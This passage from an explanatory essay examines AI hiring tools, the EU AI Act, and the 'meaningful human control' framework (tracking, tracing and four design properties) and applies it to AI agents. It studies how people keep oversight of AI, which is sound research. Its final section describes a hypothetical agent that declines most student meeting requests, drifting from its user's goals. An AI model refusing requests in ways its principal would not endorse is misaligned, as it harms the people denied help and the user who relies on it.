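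The main comparison covers 53,660 applications from people assigned directly to an AI or a human, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The AI group was also 17% more likely to be hired and stay at least a month. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly overall, though they found the AI less natural. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

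These are good results for the AI, in a large experiment with real jobs. There are two reservations about what caused them and how far they reach. Recruiters judged the human-led interviews they had conducted themselves, but reviewed the AI's interviews as outsiders, so the experiment changed the judge's position as well as the interviewer. And Jabarian himself, in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. (He took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.)

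More important for self-representation, the transcripts show that applicants asked the AI fewer questions than they asked human recruiters. In the human-led interviews, applicants who asked more questions tended to get fewer offers, so Jabarian and Henkel list the drop as one possible reason for the AI's success. But asking questions also helps applicants find out what an employer means by teamwork, so an interview can produce more offers but less negotiation.

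Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI, which counts against the idea that an AI interview is always an indignity. However, they knew that a human would review the conversation, and the choice can affect how employers see them. Those who chose the AI had lower test scores on average. Using data from the same experiment, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what happens if employers treat the choice as information about the applicant. Weaker applicants would then be worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*.

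Aka and colleagues studied an AI interviewer that talks to applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and asks follow-up questions. It then gives the recruiter a four-level rating for each skill, an overall score, and a link to the video and transcript, but recruiters seldom use the link. On such a platform, Paul could tell his whole story and Michelle might still see only his ratings and overall score.

The reports helped recruiters choose. In an experiment with 1,108 applicants who had completed the interview, 46% of the finalists chosen with the report passed a final interview with a hiring manager, compared with 29% of those chosen from CVs and an automated CV score. The manager did not know how they had been chosen. Two of the four authors are affiliated with the company that runs the platform. The jobs were technical, and a skill such as JavaScript is closer to lifting a weight than to teamwork,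 so Aizenberg and colleagues could accept the result without giving up their argument. One drawback was that about three quarters of invited applicants never completed the interview.

Human review can also involve less human judgment than the term suggests. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed felt in control of their decisions, but many let AI write the job description, interview questions and scoring rubric, and then summarise the candidate's answers. One said that people very rarely go back to the transcript. Recruiters who work this way have let software define "teamwork" before Paul applies, whereas Aizenberg and colleagues wanted job seekers and managers to define it together.

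In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and interviewed 17 people who had taken one-way AI interviews. Several objected to getting no acknowledgment of what they had said, rather than to AI as such. One believed that a language model was behind the interview and still felt that "no one was listening". Some non-native speakers said that the software had transcribed them badly.

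Sakib and colleagues then tested several interview designs with 180 people, in groups of 30, and found that letting people edit their responses improved their sense of autonomy. Van der Ploeg's participants had also valued the chance to make corrections. Editing is useful but limited, because it lets applicants correct the record of their answers but not the employer's view of those answers. A better design would show Paul the summary Michelle will read, let him dispute it, and make sure she reads his reply. AI could do much of the work, but Michelle would still have to make the effort to understand his point of view.

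### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. It also bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply this ban to recruitment, so software that read Paul's mood from his face would be illegal. The ban does not cover a tool that scores only a transcript, and it may not cover a score for conscientiousness, since conscientiousness is not an emotion.

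The Act requires oversight of high-risk systems by people with the competence and authority to overrule them. This oversight will achieve little if those people see only the summary. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must also assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but ordinary private employers need not.

Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, and applicants seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. Paul could use this to find out why he was rejected, but it would not let him talk with Michelle before the decision. He will also have to wait, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for hiring tools to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

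## Four properties of AI systems under meaningful human control

A manager with the authority to overrule a hiring score still doesn't control the hiring if she can't tell when the score is wrong. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2023) sets out what control requires besides authority. Its thirteen authors all belonged to AiTech and worked in fields ranging from engineering and computer science to philosophy and design. Aizenberg is one of five who share first authorship, so the claims are the group's, including those about job seekers that resemble his other papers. The group posted a preprint in 2021, and TU Delft announced the journal article in May 2022 (*AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics*).

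### From weapons to tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons. One worry was that such a weapon might kill civilians by mistake and leave a responsibility gap, in which no person is properly responsible for harm caused by an AI system.

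Putting an operator in the chain doesn't close this gap. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that operators have little time, see only part of the situation and tend to accept what the machine proposes. For example, a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on hardly decides anything.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for a better standard in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going out to help someone in the street fails the first test, because he sees the reason to go out but can't act on it. A victim of brainwashing fails the second, because the reasons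 behind the action are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapted the two tests into conditions called tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. A system that tracks a reason would likewise behave differently if that reason were different, and would not react to things that don't matter.

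Good results are not enough to establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies and classified new pictures correctly. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Somebody has to vary the animal and the background separately to find this out.

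*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

The same person has to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. A weapon's programmers might know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a responsibility gap, even though nobody intended any misuse.

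An engineer could accept the tracking and tracing conditions and still not know whose reasons count or how much anyone has to understand. The Delft group therefore brainstormed ways to meet the conditions and sorted the ideas into four properties. It did not build or test a system with these properties.

### What the software is for

One of the group's two scenarios is a recorded, software-scored job interview much like Paul's. The employer wants to save on screening staff and make the company more diverse. The developers trained the software on interviews with current employees and on their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists everyone who reaches it. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation of them.

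The first property is an explicit moral operational design domain, the set of situations in which a system can operate and morally ought to. Car engineers already specify an operational design domain, such as certain kinds of road and weather, outside which the human driver is responsible. The moral version also excludes situations in which the system could operate but ought not to. For example, a hammer can drive a nail or injure a person, but only driving the nail is an acceptable use.

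In hiring, the relevant reasons might include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' autonomy over how they represent themselves. These can conflict, so designers have to consult the people concerned and write down what the software is allowed to do.

Nobody in the scenario has done this. The employer wants diversity, but the software learned from people the company had already hired. If most of them are young graduates with similar accents, the software may give higher scores to applicants who speak that way, much as the animal classifier relied on snow. Under a written domain, the software could be allowed to check whether applicants have a required licence, forbidden to score faces, and required to send anyone whose speech it transcribes badly to a human interviewer.

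The software also has to stay within these limits. Some aircraft block pilot commands that would take the plane outside its safe range, and a hiring system could similarly withhold scores for an excluded group. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that moral limits are harder to enforce and will remain blurred. People therefore have to judge when to depart from them, and may decide that AI is unacceptable for the task.

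### What "conscientious" means to each side

The second property is that people and AI have compatible representations of the task, each other's abilities and the reasons at stake. In hiring, this mostly concerns what competence means. Michelle may call people conscientious if they warn their colleagues before missing a deadline. The software relies only on patterns associated with good reviews, and Paul has to guess both her criteria and the software's.

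The group suggests explaining scores in language that connects what an applicant did to what competence means in that job. If Michelle read that Paul had lost points for pausing before he spoke, she would see that the software's definition of conscientiousness differed from hers. She could then stop using the score or have the developers change it.

That would fix the mismatch between Michelle and the software, but Paul would still have had no part in deciding what the word means. The group wants job seekers and employers to agree on that meaning, so an explanation after a recorded interview comes too late.

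### Ability, authority and responsibility

The third property is that people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. The group takes the rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who wrote about human-machine systems in 2012:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

In words, people should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. The signs express an ordering, since there is no common unit for measuring ability, authority and responsibility.

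One sentence in the preprint, repeated in the published article, reverses the first half of the rule, so that authority should not be smaller than ability. This must be a slip, because both versions give the rule correctly elsewhere, but it would change the verdict on Michelle. She can set the pass mark and choose whom to hire but knows almost nothing about how the scores are produced, so under the correct rule she has too much authority for her ability. Under the reversed rule, this would not be a problem.

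The employer could fix this by training her on the software's typical errors, giving her recordings from people just below the pass mark, and holding back rejections until she has reviewed those recordings. Paul needs some ability too, and the group notes that the lack of a feedback mechanism seriously impairs applicants' ability to represent themselves.

The ordering is not enough on its own. A company where nobody was responsible for anything would satisfy it, since nobody's responsibility would exceed their authority. So lowering Michelle's responsibility to match her ability fixes the problem only if somebody else takes on the rest.

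The group's other scenario, an automated car, adds time pressure. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must supervise the car and take over when prompted. If the warning comes at the last second, the driver has full authority over the car but can't use it. Unlike Michelle, who can spend another day on the applications, the driver has to be ready before the emergency begins. The group considers shared control promising for such cases because the driver stays involved by steering together with the software.

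### Who decided to reject Paul?

The fourth property is an explicit link between what the AI does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The link has to work in both directions:

- *Forward*: people who make a morally important decision know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if software carries it out.
- *Backward*: when the system has some effect, others can readily identify the human decisions that led to it.

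The group acknowledges that this may require more than the 2018 tracing condition, because it wants people to be able to inspect the links.

Several people contributed to Paul's rejection. A developer chose tone of voice as an input. Someone in the company supplied the performance reviews, which various managers had written. Michelle set the pass mark, perhaps only because she wanted a list of twenty people. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many people the problem of many hands. A log of these decisions, with names and reasons, would repair the backward link from the rejection to the people behind it, and a values hierarchy is one way to organise the log.

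The forward link is harder to repair. A manager who gave an employee a mediocre rating years ago could not have known that it would help decide whether a stranger got a job, and keeping logs can't change that. Somebody would have to examine the old reviews and take responsibility for using them as training data. If nobody will, the company has a good reason not to use them.

### How much control is enough

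Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree, but one that completely lacks any of them is not under meaningful human control. The group sets no threshold because it thinks how much is enough depends on the setting.

This makes the claim of necessity rather weak. An employer who sends Michelle one line of explanation for each score no longer completely lacks the second property, though little has improved. The properties are more useful for comparing two designs, or finding what a design lacks, than for declaring that a system is under meaningful human control.

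People can also use a system under meaningful human control for bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, and the commander is clearly to blame. An employer who wanted to hire nobody over fifty could likewise understand the software thoroughly and record every decision.

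Whether such an employer has violated the moral operational design domain depends on who defined it. An employer who defines it alone can build prejudices into it, so the group wants an inclusive process and treats control as one of several design aims, alongside the protection of human rights. The Charter values from the 2020 paper could help here, since an employer can't remove them.

Another solution is to build morality into tracking itself. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022), who is also one of the thirteen authors, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the framework by arguing that a system should track the reasons that actually count for or against an action, whatever motivates the user. The ageist employer's system would then fail the tracking condition. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) replies with the example of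 a gambler who tells an automated car to drive to a casino, intending to bet a child's college fund. The gambler has no good reason to go, yet many people would not want the car to refuse. Kozlovski allows that a moral operational design domain could help by having the car ignore why passengers choose a destination.

### Is the concept too vague?

The group wrote partly to answer critics of meaningful human control. In 2019, Mary Cummings called the concept ill-defined in an article whose title gives "meaningful human certification" as an alternative. The same year, Merel Ekelhof objected that the concept left out the operational context in which people use weapons.

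The properties partly answer the charge of vagueness. They turn a slogan into questions that Michelle's employer can investigate, such as whether she sees the scores in time to change the outcome. But words like "appropriate" and "compatible" can still be interpreted in many ways, and certifying the system would require a threshold that the group declines to set. In 2025, Liu and Xu still found no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control.

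A somewhat loose definition, not limited to weapons, may have helped the idea spread. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies tracking and tracing to human-swarm teams in crisis management. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts them to research, where scientists have to understand a result by the standards of their own discipline.

The four properties answer Ekelhof's objection better, at least on paper, because they cover training, time, tools and the many people who shape a system before anyone operates it. In a similar debate among military lawyers, one proposal was that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control in advance, but doubt that commanders will understand such weapons well enough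 just because the procedures require it. Michelle also exercises much of her control in advance, when she chooses the software and the pass mark. Because the group worked from an invented office, it could not test whether real people in her position understand what they are choosing.

The philosopher Scott Robbins, as summarised in CASSIS's *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, also asks whether each person involved, including the *subject* of the system, has the control they need. The tracing condition requires only one person with the right understanding. If that person is Michelle, Paul knows whom to blame for his rejection but may have had no say in it. The group mentions applicants' self-representation, but designers could leave it out by deciding that applicants are not among the "relevant humans".

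### When the reasons don't settle the choice

Kozlovski's main criticism is that reasons often fail to pick out one best option. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinetist may find that neither is better, without thinking them exactly equal. A moral operational design domain can exclude bad reasons, but the good reasons that remain may not determine which option to choose. For example, one applicant may have more experience while another learns faster. If the software scores them 71 and 69, it creates a ranking that the reasons don't support.

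Kozlovski uses a case to show why this affects responsibility. Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects an applicant called April because an accredited system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe that it isn't. Kozlovski argues that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, can't explain it, and did not express his own values through it. That clears Herbert, but it doesn't yet prove a responsibility gap, because responsibility may trace back to the accreditor if it never tested for this bias.

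Explaining the score might not help Herbert much when the reasons are evenly matched. "She has more experience" is a reason to hire one applicant, but it doesn't show why experience should outweigh learning quickly. Human managers face the same difficulty, so it would be unfair to demand a perfect justification only from software. Still, Kozlovski mentions the sensible precaution of having the system flag such cases and leave them to a person. If they are as common as he thinks, the employer will save less time than it hoped.

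### Measuring control in a driving simulator

Three of the thirteen authors have since helped test whether drivers' sense of control can be measured. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers use a simulated car that steered partly by itself. In every automated trial, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. Afterwards, the drivers used a scale from 1 to 10 to rate statements based on the second, third and fourth properties, including statements about whether they had sufficient control and whether the car understood their intentions.

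The researchers predicted 15 links between these ratings and what the drivers did. The data supported only one: the more a driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later tended to feel more in control. Of these two results, only the first remains statistically significant after a standard correction for running 15 tests.

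The experiment gives some support to shared control. Drivers reacted sooner and stayed further from a collision when they and the automation steered together than when control passed back and forth between them. But the participants were young people from the university community, and the researchers used simplified versions of both modes and present the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

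The car followed a path recorded in advance and didn't understand anyone, but drivers felt understood when the wheel resisted them less. Van der Ploeg's participant had similarly recognised herself in a report he had deliberately written as nonsense. So an employer can't establish that people and software have compatible representations by asking applicants whether they felt understood.

### AI agents

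The hiring software in the scenario produces a score and stops, which gives Michelle an obvious moment to intervene, but an AI agent carries out many steps on its own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If the leader approves every step, she might as well do the work herself, but if she only reviews overall patterns later, the harm may already have happened.

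The harm in their example is easy to miss because the agent declines each meeting for a good reason, such as the slot being taken or the topic being minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The agent has responded to the immediate reasons and failed to track its user's broader commitment to mentoring. A recruiting agent could fail in the same way if it rejected applicants who can't make a daytime interview and so excluded nearly everyone who cares for a relative.

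Baum and colleagues want a person to exercise much of her control over an AI agent in advance, by writing down its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must call a human. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions. This resembles a moral operational design domain, but with more attention to how people correct the agent after it has gone wrong. The proposal is philosophical, and they have not tested it. They recognise that written instructions have no effect unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to them.

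They hold her answerable for the agent's conduct even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This is in tension with the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. She can write instructions for a commercial agent, but she probably can't retrain it if it ignores them. Being answerable is a lighter burden than being to blame, since it means that she owes the students an explanation. Baum and colleagues also distinguish between failing to give the agent the right instructions and the agent failing to follow them, so different people can be responsible for each. To tell which kind of failure it was, she would need the developer to provide records of what the agent did and why.
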